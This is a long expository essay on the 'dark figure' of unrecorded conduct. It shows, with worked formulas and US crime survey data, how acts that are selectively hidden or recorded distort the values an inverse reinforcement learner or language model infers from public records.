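# Private, stigmatized and illegal behavior missing from public behavioral records

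## What behavioral records leave out

Behavioral records are the traces that people's conduct leaves in writing, images, video and statistics. They have systematic gaps because people keep quiet about much of their intimate life, their rule-breaking, the habits that embarrass them and a fair amount of their kindness. Criminologists call crime missing from official counts the "dark figure", and the same idea applies to all kinds of conduct. The gaps matter to anyone who tries to work out what people value from what they visibly do. Historians and economists have long done this, and more recently so have AI systems that learn about people largely from public text.

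### One ordinary day

Suppose a woman with an office job has an ordinary Tuesday. She and her husband have sex before the alarm goes off. She drives to work ten miles an hour over the limit and passes no speed cameras. She works her eight hours, except for fifteen minutes spent searching the web about a rash, and takes home a box of the company's pens. On the way she smokes a cigarette, though her family believes she has quit, then carries a neighbor's shopping up three flights of stairs. She cooks dinner, posts a photograph of it, sends her brother money for his rent and watches television until bed.

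The public record is the text, images, video and published statistics that an outsider can obtain. A stranger searching it would find only the dinner. Her bank has a record of the transfer and a search company has a record of her search about the rash, but both keep those records private. The speeding, the pens, the cigarette and the shopping exist only in a few people's memories.

Even a government survey that covers whole days records only an outline of them. For the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), interviewers phoned about 6,100 Americans during 2025 and asked each how they had spent the previous day, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. The average day included 9.80 hours of personal care (mostly sleep), 5.16 of leisure, 3.32 of work and 1.99 of household chores. The work figure is low because it includes weekends and people without jobs. Interviewers record one main activity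 at a time and, except for childcare, nothing done alongside it, so smoking while driving counts only as driving.

Behavioral records leave out some details deliberately. Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey (ATUS) Coding Rules* (2025), interviewers do not ask where people were or who was with them during sleep, grooming or sex, because the answers are sensitive. Kindness can also go unrecorded as a side effect of how activities are coded. If a man mows the lawn as a favor to the brother he lives with, the coders file it under lawn care.

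### The dark figure

Officials worried about unknown crime before they had good counts of known crime. Ledebur's *Knowledge of the unknown* (2021) traces the worry to criminal investigators in the German territories around 1800, who saw itinerant thieves and vagabonds as a serious danger. France began collecting national court statistics in 1825, which gave officials figures on known crime to consider alongside this worry.

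Kivivuori (2011), in *Discovery of Hidden Crime*, traces *Dunkelziffer*, the German word for "dark figure", to a 1908 dissertation by Shigema Oba, a Japanese prosecutor writing in Germany. Reference works often credit the term, apparently wrongly, to Adolphe Quetelet, the Belgian astronomer and statistician who analyzed those French numbers.

In *Research on the Propensity for Crime at Different Ages* (1831, translated 1984), Quetelet pointed out that the courts know only some of the crimes people commit, and that the total will probably never be known. He credited Alphonse de Candolle with noticing this too. He thought crime statistics were useless unless the ratio of offenses judged to offenses committed stayed nearly constant, though he expected the ratio to vary by offense. For murder in a well-policed country, he put it close to one, since people notice when somebody disappears, but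 for theft it could be very small. He thought it depended on how active the police and courts were, how carefully the guilty hid, how reluctant victims were to complain and whether they knew they had been wronged. The ratio would hold steady as long as these causes did. The regularity of the French court figures reassured him. Each year, 7,000 to 7,300 people came before the criminal tribunals, which convicted about 61 in every 100.

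Recorded crime is not a constant share of all crime. A steady number of court cases is good evidence about the courts, but it is compatible with almost any amount of crime outside them. Finland's ban on alcohol from 1919 to 1932 is a counterexample to the constant ratio. The criminologist Veli Verkko argued at the time that enforcement varied so much between regions that the statistics reflected policing more than drinking. By 1928 the criminologist Thorsten Sellin was rejecting the constant ratio outright, and Haverkamp (2020), in *An Overview of the Research on the Dark Figure of Crime*, credits mid-century British and American research with finally disproving it.

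Quetelet's ratio is still the right quantity to think about, even though it varies. Its general name is the recording probability, which is the chance that an act of a given kind enters the record available to a learner.

Biderman and Reiss (1967), in *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime*, later defined the dark figure as occurrences that count as crimes by some criteria but are missing from the statistics of the agency that supplied the data. The dark figure therefore depends on the data source. A theft that a shop records but never reports is part of the dark figure for police statistics, but not for the shop's own records. The dark figure also depends on the standard for what counts as a crime. Biderman and Reiss describe a long dispute on this point between "realists", who wanted data as close as possible to all the crime that really takes place, and "institutionalists", who held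 that crime has a valid meaning only through society's organized response to it.

They argued that anyone assessing a new way of uncovering hidden crime should ask which acts it selects before asking how many it finds. A survey that uncovered a million extra bicycle thefts and no extra domestic assaults would bring the total closer to the truth, but it might well make the proportions of each crime less accurate.

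The dark figure can include any act that occurs but does not appear in the record meant to count it, whether or not the act is a crime. Quetelet imagined a society that registered acts of courage and virtue every day, as it registered crimes, and thought that statisticians could then measure virtue by age. Senger (1986), in *Darkened Figures of Criminology*, includes tax evasion, illegal gambling, drug use and traffic violations in the criminal dark figure, and concludes that most Americans have added to it.

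### Where an act drops out

The theft of a coat from a department store enters police records only if someone notices and reports it. A manager who finds one coat too few at stocktaking may put it down to a clerical error. Sellin reported in the 1930s that Philadelphia department stores mostly did not tell the police about thefts.

An official then has to record the act correctly. The encyclopedia entry *Statistics: Reporting Systems and Methods* explains that under the traditional rules of the FBI's Uniform Crime Reports, police count only the most serious of several listed crimes in one incident, with an exception for arson. If a man breaks into a house and kills the owner, police count the murder but not the burglary. Whoever holds the record then has to publish it. A store's own list of losses may be much fuller than the police file, but the store doesn't publish it.

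The last loss occurs when people assemble text to train language models. They commonly filter out pages with sexual or abusive language, and they may strip out personal details. Their reasons are usually good, but these steps can also remove accurate accounts of what people did.

The chance that such a theft ends up in a dataset is the product of the chances that it gets through each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone notices half of all such thefts and reports 40% of those, the police properly log 80% of the reports, half of those logs are published, and a dataset builder keeps 90% of what is published. The dataset then includes 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 7%, of the thefts, even though each step keeps at least 40% of what reaches it. Sellin argued in 1931 that a crime rate loses value as an index with every procedural step away from the crime itself.

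People can write about thefts they have committed, and researchers can ask about them directly. This recovers much of what behavioral records leave out, but never all of it. Haverkamp separates the "relative" dark figure of crime, which surveys can reveal, from an "absolute" or "double" dark figure, which they miss. The people involved may not regard what happened as a crime, may have forgotten it, or may be as unwilling to tell a researcher as they would be to tell the police.

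### Four kinds of missing conduct

People keep acts off the record for different reasons, and the reason is a fair guide to the direction of the record's bias.

Some conduct is intimate but legitimate, such as sex between spouses, washing, private prayer and nursing a dying parent. The people involved see nothing wrong with it but consider it nobody else's business. A learner that rarely sees such conduct may conclude that it takes up little of human life or matters little to the people who do it.

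Other conduct harms nobody but can still damage a person's reputation. Homosexuality a century ago is an obvious example, and it prompted some of the earliest attempts to measure hidden behavior. In 1901 the Dutch physician Lucien von Römer sent an anonymous questionnaire about sexual orientation to 600 students in Amsterdam and got 308 back. Kivivuori places this work in a campaign against the German law that made homosexual acts a crime. The campaign's supporters argued that such common behavior must be normal. Conduct can also move between the stigmatized and illegal categories, because legislatures can criminalize it and later repeal the law.

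People also hide harmful or illegal conduct, such as theft, assault in the home and cheating on taxes. Offenders stay silent because they fear punishment, but victims hide these acts too. Haverkamp notes that victims of sexual offenses are less willing to tell an interviewer about them than to disclose them on a form they fill in alone, and she attributes this to shame.

Finally, behavioral records leave out kind acts that nobody announces, such as doing a neighbor's shopping or paying a brother's rent. The giver may feel that mentioning the act would spoil it, or may want to spare the other person embarrassment. Leaving out these acts makes people look worse than they are, and there is no reason to expect this to cancel the opposite error from missing thefts.

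The usual term "sensitive behavior" covers conduct that could bring shame, punishment or intrusion if disclosed. Private acts of kindness mostly fall outside this term, which may be one reason they get less attention.

Hidden conduct differs from conduct that goes unrecorded because it is dull. On an average day 81% of Americans do some household chore, and hardly any of them write about it. Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Asking people directly separates the dull from the hidden. They will readily tell a time-use interviewer about the laundry, but the motive that kept them from recording that they took pens also discourages them from admitting it when asked.

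### Inferring values from recorded choices

How missing acts could mislead a learner depends on how it infers values from behavior. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, a number representing how good each act or outcome is, and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. The learner in Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) instead starts from the behavior and looks for a reward that would explain it.

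A driver who keeps taking the slower coastal road presumably values the view. This kind of inference becomes much more useful when applied to many drivers. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is its largest published application, in which researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

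People do not always pick the option they like best, so most versions add a noisy-choice model. It assumes that people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to exp(β × reward):

P(option) = exp(β × reward of that option) ÷ sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

The number β sets how reliably a person chooses the option with the higher reward. Suppose coffee has a reward of 1 and tea a reward of 0. If β is 0, the person picks at random. If β is 1, they choose coffee 73% of the time, and if β is 3, 95% of the time. The learner uses the same relationship to infer rewards from choices. If it assumes β is 1 and observes the person choosing coffee 73% of the time, it infers that coffee is worth one unit more than tea. When a choice has later consequences, its reward must also include the value of what is likely to follow.

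The learner treats how often a behavior appears in the record as evidence of how much the person values it. If the person drinks half of their coffee in secret, the inferred value of coffee falls, although their taste has not changed.

Even with a complete record, the method is limited because many different rewards can explain the same behavior, a difficulty that Rawat and Rust treat as fundamental. The noisy-choice model also misrepresents human limitations, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) acknowledges, because a person would need a perfect estimate of every option's value to follow it exactly. Researchers use it anyway because, as the same paper shows, someone who always chooses their favorite option reveals nothing about how they rank the rest, so a learner needs to see some less-preferred choices to recover the full ordering. This is a problem for a learner that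 relies on public records, since lapses are among the things people most like to hide.

Economists instead assume that the person always chooses the best option, and they attribute the noise to reasons the observer cannot see. Their model allows for hidden reasons but not hidden acts, because the standard method still assumes that the observer sees which option the person took.

Research on incomplete data has mostly addressed gaps that don't come from concealment. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, Mai, Low and colleagues (2019) study vehicles whose GPS signal is intermittent. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) consider records that lack something the decision-maker knew at the time. They calculate the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal,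 and test this on intensive-care data, among other cases. Concealed acts may leave no visible gap in a record, unlike a lost GPS signal, which also doesn't usually depend on what the driver was ashamed of.

A learner that can ask questions can partly guard against gaps in the record. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) shows a person pairs of possible actions and picks the pair whose answer should tell it most about the reward, so its questions focus on what it is least sure of. A passive learner cannot ask questions or set up tests, and if its source never records some kind of act, reading more from that source will not help. A language model is in roughly this position during the first stage of its training, when it learns to predict text that other people collected. It does not calculate rewards with the formula above, but it too has to learn about people from what someone wrote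 down and someone else kept.

How wrong would a learner be about human values if it saw only the public record, and in which direction would it err for each kind of missing behavior? More data cannot settle the harder, underlying question of whether what people do in private is better evidence of their values than what they are willing to do in front of others.

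## How missing acts distort an inferred reward

A learner that treats the public record as a full account of what people do will infer their values incorrectly. The size of the error depends on how often each kind of act is recorded, and the noisy-choice model is simple enough that the error can be calculated exactly.

### The bias formula

Let R(a) stand for the reward of an act a, and r(a) for its recording probability. Under the noisy-choice model, people choose a with probability proportional to exp(β × R(a)). A fraction r(a) of those acts then enters the record, so the act's share of the record is proportional to

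r(a) × exp(β × R(a))

Since r(a) is the same number as exp(ln r(a)), where ln is the natural logarithm, this equals

exp(β × [R(a) + (1/β) × ln r(a)])

The result has exactly the form of the noisy-choice model, but with a different reward in the square brackets. A learner that ignores recording fits the ordinary model to the record and so arrives at

inferred reward of a = R(a) + (1/β) × ln r(a) + constant

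The constant can be ignored because it is the same for every act and only differences in reward affect choices. The probability that an act is recorded is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0. Acts that are rarely recorded therefore lose the most inferred reward.

Suppose β equals 1 and people do act B twice as often as act A. The record includes one in 100 instances of A and one in 10,000 instances of B.

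| | Act A | Act B |
|---|---|---|
| Times done | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Recording probability | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Times in the record | 10,000 | 200 |
| True reward, relative to A | 0 | +0.69 |
| Inferred reward, relative to A | 0 | −3.91 |

The true reward difference between B and A is ln 2, or +0.69. The learner's data contain 50 As for every B, so it infers a difference of ln(1/50), or −3.91. The error is ln(1/100), or −4.61, which is the logarithm of the ratio of B's recording probability to A's. The learner would predict about a 2% chance that the next choice is B, when the real chance is 67%.

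Collecting more of the same data reduces only the random error. With a hundred times as many acts, the record would contain about 1,000,000 As and 20,000 Bs, which is still 50 to 1. The learner's estimate would stay at −3.91, but its 95% margin would shrink from about ±0.14 to ±0.014, which makes the wrong estimate look much more precise.

When recording is selective, the wrong rewards reproduce the record perfectly, so the learner has no sign of an error. A mistaken model of people, by contrast, sometimes fits badly enough to be detected. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), for example, simulated drivers overlook some of the obstacles around them, and a learner that assumes unlimited attention cannot find rewards that account for how they drive.

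### When the error shrinks and when it grows

If every act has the same recording probability, ln r(a) is the same for all of them and becomes part of the constant. The record therefore needs to catch every kind of act at the same rate, even if that rate is low. A record that caught one in a thousand acts of each kind would give the right rewards once it was large enough. But if people did B twice as often as A, a record that caught 90% of the As and 30% of the Bs would contain half of all acts and still wrongly rank A above B.

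The error also grows as choices get noisier, because of the factor 1/β. Suppose the true reward difference is still 0.69 and the recording probabilities are unchanged. If β is 10, people choose B about a thousand times as often as A. Recording cuts this ratio by a factor of 100, leaving ten Bs for each A, so the learner gets the order right but puts the difference at 0.23. If β is 0.1, people choose almost at random, and the record has about 93 As for each B. Only a very large reward difference could make such random choosers favor A so heavily, so the learner infers −45. The odds are off by a factor of 100 at any β, so noisier choices worsen the learner's estimate of how much people care but not its predictions of their behavior.

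If r(a) is 0, the logarithm has no finite value. If the act is on the learner's list of options but never appears in the record, the learner will infer the lowest reward its method allows. More often the act won't be on the list. The learner can still get the rewards of the other acts right relative to one another, but it will infer no reward for the missing act, and nothing in the record will show that the act is missing. A very small recording probability has much the same effect in a small record. If people in the example had done 3,000 acts instead of 3 million, the expected number of recorded Bs would be 0.2.

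The derivation assumes that people choose according to the noisy-choice model, that each act is a single decision without later consequences, that the learner knows β and the options, and that nothing false enters the record. It also assumes that people value what they do often, which would be disputable even with a complete record. If the recording probability varies between occasions, the formula still works with the average over the occasions when people do the act. The shakiest assumption is that recording does not affect the choice, since drivers slow down for speed cameras.

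### What economists do about skewed samples

Transport economists faced this problem in the 1970s, when their own sampling methods skewed the data. Manski and Lerman (1977), in *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples*, studied surveys that select people by the choices they have already made. In their commuting example, interviewing transit users at the station and drivers at the parking lot costs less than visiting commuters at home, but the mix of answers then depends on how many interviews the researcher does in each place. They showed that a researcher can still recover the preferences behind the choices. According to *An efficient method of moments estimator for discrete choice models*, researchers also commonly use such samples because one of the choices is very rare.

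In *A Data Fusion Approach for Ride-sourcing Demand Estimation*, Krueger, Bierlaire and Bansal (2022) studied when people in Chicago use services like Uber. They added 60,000 taxi and ride-service trips from city records to 12,593 trips from a household survey. Cars accounted for 52.1% of trips in the population but only 6.6% in the combined sample, while taxis rose from 0.4% to 27.6%. To correct for this when fitting the model, they added a term to each option's utility (the economists' word for reward), equal to the logarithm of the option's share in the sample divided by its share in the population. Apart from a constant, this term is the ln r(a) of the bias formula, with β fixed at 1. Based on their figures, the model would have overrated the utility of taxis relative to cars by about 6.3 without the correction, a larger error than in the invented example.

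Hosek (1979) reports in *An introduction to estimation with choice-based sample data* that, in the economists' version of the noisy-choice model, uncorrected data give correct estimates of everything except the intercepts. An intercept is an option's basic appeal after allowing for measured features such as price. A learner with a skewed record could therefore get the basic appeal of smoking badly wrong and still correctly estimate how smokers respond to the price of cigarettes.

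That protection requires a separate intercept for each act, and it fails if recording also depends on who does the act. Suppose cashiers and executives steal from their employer equally often, but the employer catches cashiers four times as often. If honest days enter the record at the same rate for both, a learner with β = 1 will estimate the reward for stealing to be 1.39 higher for cashiers than for executives.

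A learner that knows the recording probabilities can also correct the intercepts. It counts each recorded A as 100 acts and each recorded B as 10,000, which restores the million As and 2 million Bs. Krueger and colleagues could take the population shares from the household survey, where few people have a reason to lie about taking the bus. For hidden conduct, someone has to estimate the true frequency by other means to get these probabilities, and even a small error can matter. In the example, A is really 100 times as likely as B to be recorded, and a learner that put this ratio at 40 would still rank the acts in the wrong order.

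The correction is easy to confuse with the one used in sampling of alternatives, a method the economist Daniel McFadden introduced in 1978. A family looking for a home may have thousands to choose from, and calculating with all of them is slow, so the researcher keeps the home the family chose and a few others. *A Bayesian perspective on sampling of alternatives* (Dekker and Bansal, 2021) explains that the researcher must here too add a logarithm to each option's utility. It is the logarithm of the probability of drawing that particular short list if that option had been the chosen one. This term often cancels. *Consistent Estimation in Logit Models Using Historical Choices as Practical Consideration Set* (Guevara, 2026) gives an example with ten options, where the researcher keeps the chosen one and two of the other nine at random. The term cancels because the probability of drawing any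 given list is 1/36 whichever of its three options the person chose.

In McFadden's setup, the researcher sees every choice and discards only options that people turned down, whereas concealment removes choices they made. For cases where nobody knows which options a person considered, Guevara proposes using a list of that person's past choices, and he shows that this can work if circumstances stay the same. It would not help a learner correct for concealment, because the acts people hide today are mostly missing from their past records too.

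### Missing stretches and missing reasons

Researchers have studied two kinds of incomplete data that resemble hidden conduct but are easier to handle, or at least to notice.

When a taxi's GPS signal drops out, the recorded points on either side of the gap still show where the car was before and after. Mai and colleagues use these points to calculate, for any proposed set of rewards, the probability of getting from one to the other by any route. They do this by solving a set of linear equations, without listing the routes. On real taxi data, this method beat both ignoring the gaps and filling them with sampled routes. Sampling too few routes could be worse than ignoring the gaps. Most hidden acts have no recorded point on either side, but stocktaking can provide them. A shopkeeper who had a coat in April and has neither the coat nor a receipt in May knows that something happened in between.

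In the other kind of gap, the dataset omits something the decision-maker knew. Benac and colleagues imagine doctors who give Treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and Treatment B to everyone else. Suppose the dataset records every treatment but not blood pressure, the reason for each choice. B then appears three times as often as A, and a standard learner may infer that B is better and that 25% of the doctors' decisions are mistakes. The data are equally consistent with every decision being right. Choosing between these readings depends on whether one trusts the dataset or the doctors, and Benac and colleagues trust the doctors.

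A hidden act often explains a visible one. A woman who quietly pays her brother's rent may take cheap vacations and drive an old car as a result. A learner that observes the car but not the rent will miss her generosity and infer that she likes old cars. The bias formula covers only the failure to detect her generosity.

### Small errors in the model of people

Any model of human behavior is slightly wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this for reward learning in general in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured the model's error by its KL divergence from real behavior, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, which is 0 when they match.

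Their negative result applies to continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. They show that, for any dataset and any assumed model, a person's behavior could be as close to the model as one likes while the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. They construct such a person by changing the model's probabilities only at the exact actions that appear in the dataset. They regard this construction as contrived and unlikely to occur in practice.

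If a condition called strong log-concavity holds, the expected squared error in an inferred reward is at most 2/c times the divergence between the model of people and their actual behavior, where c measures how sharply the logarithm of an action's probability curves as the reward changes. Roughly, the condition requires that if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely again. A better model of people then guarantees a tighter limit on the error. In grid mazes and a moon-landing video game, including tests with real players, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the reward.

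Selective recording is a more worrying case. A learner that ignores it treats recording as part of how people behave. In the worked example the divergence is large, at 0.99. But suppose B makes up only one in a thousand of the things people do, and its recording probability is still a hundredth of A's. The divergence then falls below 0.001, because the model is nearly right about almost everything people do, but the error in the reward of B is still −4.61. This can happen without a contrived example whenever an act is both rare and hidden, as many of the gravest acts are. The limit that Hong and colleagues proved still holds, but c becomes tiny when an act hardly ever appears, which makes the limit too loose to be useful.

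### Publishing as a second choice

So far r(a) has been a fixed property of each act, as if chance determined which acts were recorded. Often, though, the person who did the act decides whether it is recorded. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, suggest a general way to interpret such decisions, by working out what else the person could have done and assuming that they chose roughly the best option. Someone who switches off a robot could have let it carry on, so they must have thought its plan was worse than stopping. If they could also have corrected the robot's path, their choice to switch it off instead gives more information about their preferences. Jeon and colleagues call this choice between kinds of feedback a "meta-choice".

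The same reasoning applies to posting a photograph of dinner. Let V(a) be what a person gains from having others know about an act. It includes approval and attention, minus any shame, risk or bother. Keeping quiet has a value of 0. If the noisy-choice model governs this decision too, with the same β, the probability of publishing is exp(β × V(a)) ÷ (1 + exp(β × V(a))). For acts that people rarely publish, this is very nearly exp(β × V(a)), and the bias formula turns into

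inferred reward of a ≈ R(a) + V(a) + constant

The learner's inferred reward is the sum of how much people value doing something and how much they value being known to have done it, and the learner cannot separate the two using the record. In the worked example, V is about −4.6 for A and −9.2 for B. Both are negative because most acts are not worth announcing. The difference between these two values is nearly seven times the true difference in reward, so the inferred ranking mostly reflects what people are willing to be seen doing.

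This reading fits less well when police officers, victims or neighbors record an act, because V(a) then has to cover their motives as well as the actor's. Similarly, a dataset builder who filters out sexual pages expresses their own preference, not that of the people on those pages. Some people also do things mainly to post about them, so publishing is hardly a separate choice.

### What a learner can infer from silence

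A learner that models people as hiding things can try to draw conclusions from what is missing. Jeon and colleagues tested a simple version with simulated people and a robot that had to reach a goal without crossing lava. A person could correct the robot's path or switch it off, and switched it off when every possible correction led through lava. A learner that accounted for the unused corrections then assigned a higher probability to lava being bad. It later chose better routes elsewhere than a learner that used only the feedback it received.

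Treating the kind of feedback people give as evidence backfires if they didn't choose it deliberately. When simulated people picked the kind of feedback at random, a learner that treated their choice as informative ended up with badly distorted beliefs. By the same logic, a learner that treated every silence as concealment would wrongly infer that people are ashamed of mundane things they just don't mention, such as doing laundry.

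How much we can infer from an act's absence from the record depends on r, the probability that each occurrence is recorded. Jeon and colleagues describe earlier work in which a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or over a carpet. The carpet is untrodden, so the robot infers that people avoid walking on it. That inference is sound because carpets keep footprints, but most conduct is less likely to leave a trace. If people do an act n times, the chance that no occurrence is recorded is (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is 1 in 10,000, a hundred acts would leave no record 99% of the time, so an empty record is almost no evidence that they didn't happen. An empty record does limit how often the act is likely to have happened, because if people had done it more than about 30,000 times, there would have been at least a 95% chance of a record. When r is 1 in 100, that limit is about 300.

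If the learner has only rough bounds on how much people hide, it can at best infer a range for the difference in reward. Suppose it has the record from the worked example, and B's chance of being recorded is somewhere between a thousandth of A's and equal to A's. The true difference in reward could then be anything from −3.91 to +3.00. This range is unsatisfyingly wide, but it contains the true difference, which lies outside the tiny margin of error around the single estimate of −3.91.

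A learner can infer much more from a lack of records if it has a separate estimate of how often people do the act. Dividing the number of recorded acts by that estimate gives the recording probability, which the learner can use to roughly estimate V(a). A lack of records means little if the act is rare, but if the act is common, it suggests that people find the act dull or would rather others didn't know about it, and the learner can't tell which from the record alone.

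### The "laws" of prevalence and extremity

One popular rule of thumb, the Law of Prevalence, holds that whatever people have strong reasons to hide is many times more common than it appears. Another, the Law of Extremity, holds that if people hide something partly because others think it shocking or dangerous, the typical case is far milder than its public image. Neither is a scientific law, and the bias formula helps to show which parts of them follow from arithmetic.

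Whether the Law of Prevalence is true depends on what "appears" means. If it means the number of recorded cases, the law is right about the direction for almost any act, hidden or not, because the true number is the recorded number divided by r(a). Even laundry is many times more common than the record suggests. If it means the act's share of the record, the true share is larger only when the act's recording probability is below the average for all acts. That average is very low, since most of what people do is too dull for anyone to write down. The law also overlooks people who want an act exposed. Shoplifters want to hide, but police and newspapers write about them. If one theft in 1,000 and one load of dishes in a million were recorded, a learner would overestimate how common theft is relative to washing dishes by a factor of 1,000. Murder is the clearest exception to the law, if Quetelet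 was right that nearly all murders come to light in a well-policed country.

If "appears" refers to what people would guess, the law becomes a claim about psychology that no formula can settle. Its supporters point out that when a stigma fades, visible cases usually multiply, as happened with homosexuality. This is evidence for the law, but the number of visible cases is the number of acts multiplied by the recording probability, so a fourfold rise could come from more acts, a higher recording probability, or both. Left-handedness is another favorite example. Many more people write with their left hand now than in 1900, when schools punished it. But most left-handed children then learned to write with their right hand rather than secretly using their left, so the punishment suppressed the act itself and hid only the inclination.

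The examples also come from behavior that turned out to be common. In early modern Europe, anyone who tried to make a pact with the devil had good reason to hide it, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that such pacts were many times more common than they seemed. Undercounting is reasonable to expect when only the people involved know about an act and all of them want to keep it secret. The claim that the true count is many times higher is a conjecture until someone measures it, as crime surveys have done for some offenses.

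The Law of Extremity has a clearer mechanism. Severe cases are more likely to be recorded because they more often end in a hospital, a courtroom or a newspaper. Suppose that 100 cases of a stigmatized behavior include 90 mild and 10 severe ones, and that 1% of the mild cases and 40% of the severe ones are recorded. On average, the record will contain 0.9 mild cases and 4 severe ones, so about 82% of recorded cases are severe, compared with 10% of all cases. With β at 1, a learner would infer that the severe form's reward is 1.49 higher than the mild form's, when it is actually 2.20 lower. The FBI's traditional rule of counting only the most serious offense also skews the record toward severe cases.

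This result depends on severe cases being easier to see than mild ones, and sometimes they are harder to see. Someone hiding a fortune from the tax office can afford better advice than someone hiding income from a weekend job. A victim whose abuser controls the phone and the front door may be less able to report than one who can leave. If the two recording probabilities in the example were swapped, only about 0.3% of visible cases would be severe, and the behavior would look much safer than it is. The Law of Extremity is therefore a reasonable first guess for behavior that people notice mainly when it goes wrong, such as heavy drinking, but it is dangerous to assume it holds when the worst offenders are also the best at hiding.

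## Crime surveys: what victims and offenders report that police files lack

Crime is the best-measured kind of hidden conduct because it often has a victim who can describe it. Researchers can ask a random sample of people what happened to them and whether the police found out, then use the answers to estimate how likely each kind of crime is to come to police attention, the first step toward the public record.

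### How the American survey works

The Census Bureau has carried out the National Crime Victimization Survey for the US Justice Department since 1973. In a typical year it interviews about 240,000 people aged 12 or over in 150,000 households. A household stays in the sample for three and a half years, and every six months its members answer questions about the previous six months. The first interview is usually in person, and later ones are often by phone.

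Interviewers jog people's memories with short cues, such as asking whether anyone has attacked them with "anything like a baseball bat, frying pan, scissors, or stick", and encourage them to mention an incident even if they aren't certain it was a crime. The interviewer then asks detailed questions about each incident, and statisticians use the answers to classify the offense. The interviewer also asks whether the police found out, and why or why not. One adult answers for the whole household about burglaries and thefts. When a victim has suffered too many similar incidents to tell them apart, the statisticians accept the victim's estimate of the number, up to ten.

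*Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates that Americans experienced 6.7 million violent and 13.1 million property victimizations that year, including threats and failed attempts. The police learned of 47.9% of the violent victimizations and 30.5% of the property ones.

| Type of crime | Estimated number, 2024 | Share the police heard about |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 841,120 | 75.0% |
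| Robbery | 642,150 | 73.4% |
| Aggravated assault | 1,341,950 | 69.1% |
| Burglary or trespassing | 1,609,650 | 40.7% |
| Simple assault | 4,126,640 | 40.4% |
| Other theft | 10,618,790 | 25.4% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 560,890 | 23.6% |

These differences distort the mix of crimes as well as the total. Other thefts, such as a bicycle taken from a porch, outnumber vehicle thefts by about 12.6 to 1, but among thefts the police heard about, the ratio is only 4.3 to 1. If a learner were trained only on those thefts and used the noisy-choice model with β = 1, the bias formula implies that this single step of data loss would make its reward for other theft about 1.1 too low relative to vehicle theft.

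### Severity and its exception

Victims are more likely to call the police about serious crimes. Aggravated assaults, roughly those involving a weapon or a serious injury, make up 25% of all assaults in the survey but 36% of those the police heard about, as the Law of Extremity predicts. The police also heard about 75% of violent crimes involving a gun. Vehicle theft probably tops the table partly because insurers usually want a police report.

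Sexual assault is an exception to the pattern because it is among the most serious crimes in the survey, yet the police were less likely to hear about it than about a stolen bicycle. The survey has nearly nine sexual assaults for every ten robberies, but fewer than three for every ten among crimes the police heard about. Someone working from police reports would conclude that robbery is far more common than sexual assault.

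The 23.6% figure is imprecise. A year earlier it was 46.0%, and Tapp and Coen mark the fall as statistically significant at the 95% level. But they had only half the usual sample, 109,341 people, because the other half answered a new questionnaire. About 0.14% of the population were victims of rape or sexual assault in 2024, so a sample of that size should include only about 150 of them. The 95% range is about 10% to 37% for the 2024 figure and 30% to 62% for the 2023 figure. If the two years' errors are independent, the 95% range for the fall is about 1 to 43 percentage points.

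Victims' behavior probably did not change that much in one year. The survey's figures for 2021 and 2022 were both between 21% and 22%, so 2023 looks like the outlier. The share of robberies that came to police attention also jumped, from 42.4% to 73.4%, while the share of sexual assaults halved. Sexual assault victims do seem to call the police less often than robbery victims, but the exact percentage is unreliable. To estimate a total from police reports, a researcher would have to multiply them by a number between 2.7 and 10.

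Crime surveys suffer from nonresponse as well as sampling error. Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, reports that only about 49% of the people selected for the 2024 survey took part, compared with close to 90% in 1993. Among people aged 18 to 24, who are the most frequent victims in a typical year, about 40% took part. Statisticians give more weight to the young people who did answer, but that helps only if those who refused had similar experiences.

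### Why victims stay silent

Tapp and Coen list several reasons why victims don't go to the police. Some think the crime was too trivial, or that the police would not or could not do anything. Others consider it a personal matter, fear reprisals, or don't want to get the offender into trouble.

These reasons keep different kinds of crime out of police files. Triviality alone would leave the files short of minor crimes but fairly complete for serious ones. Fear and loyalty can keep out very serious crimes, and they matter most when the victim knows the offender and will have to see them again. Sexual assault is low in the table, probably because fear, loyalty and shame outweigh the effect of severity.

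Whether the police hear about a crime also depends on the victim's age. They heard about 22% of violent crimes against people aged 12 to 17 but 58% of those against people aged 65 or over. According to the survey, teenagers suffer violence at nearly four times the rate of older people, but the rate is only one and a half times as high when counting just the crimes known to the police.

### The new questionnaire

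The old questionnaire dated from 1992 and still included questions about stolen VCRs. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, which runs the survey, designed a replacement partly to measure sexual assault better, and half the 2024 sample answered it. Because households were randomly assigned to the two versions, comparing them is close to an experiment on how much the questions affect the results.

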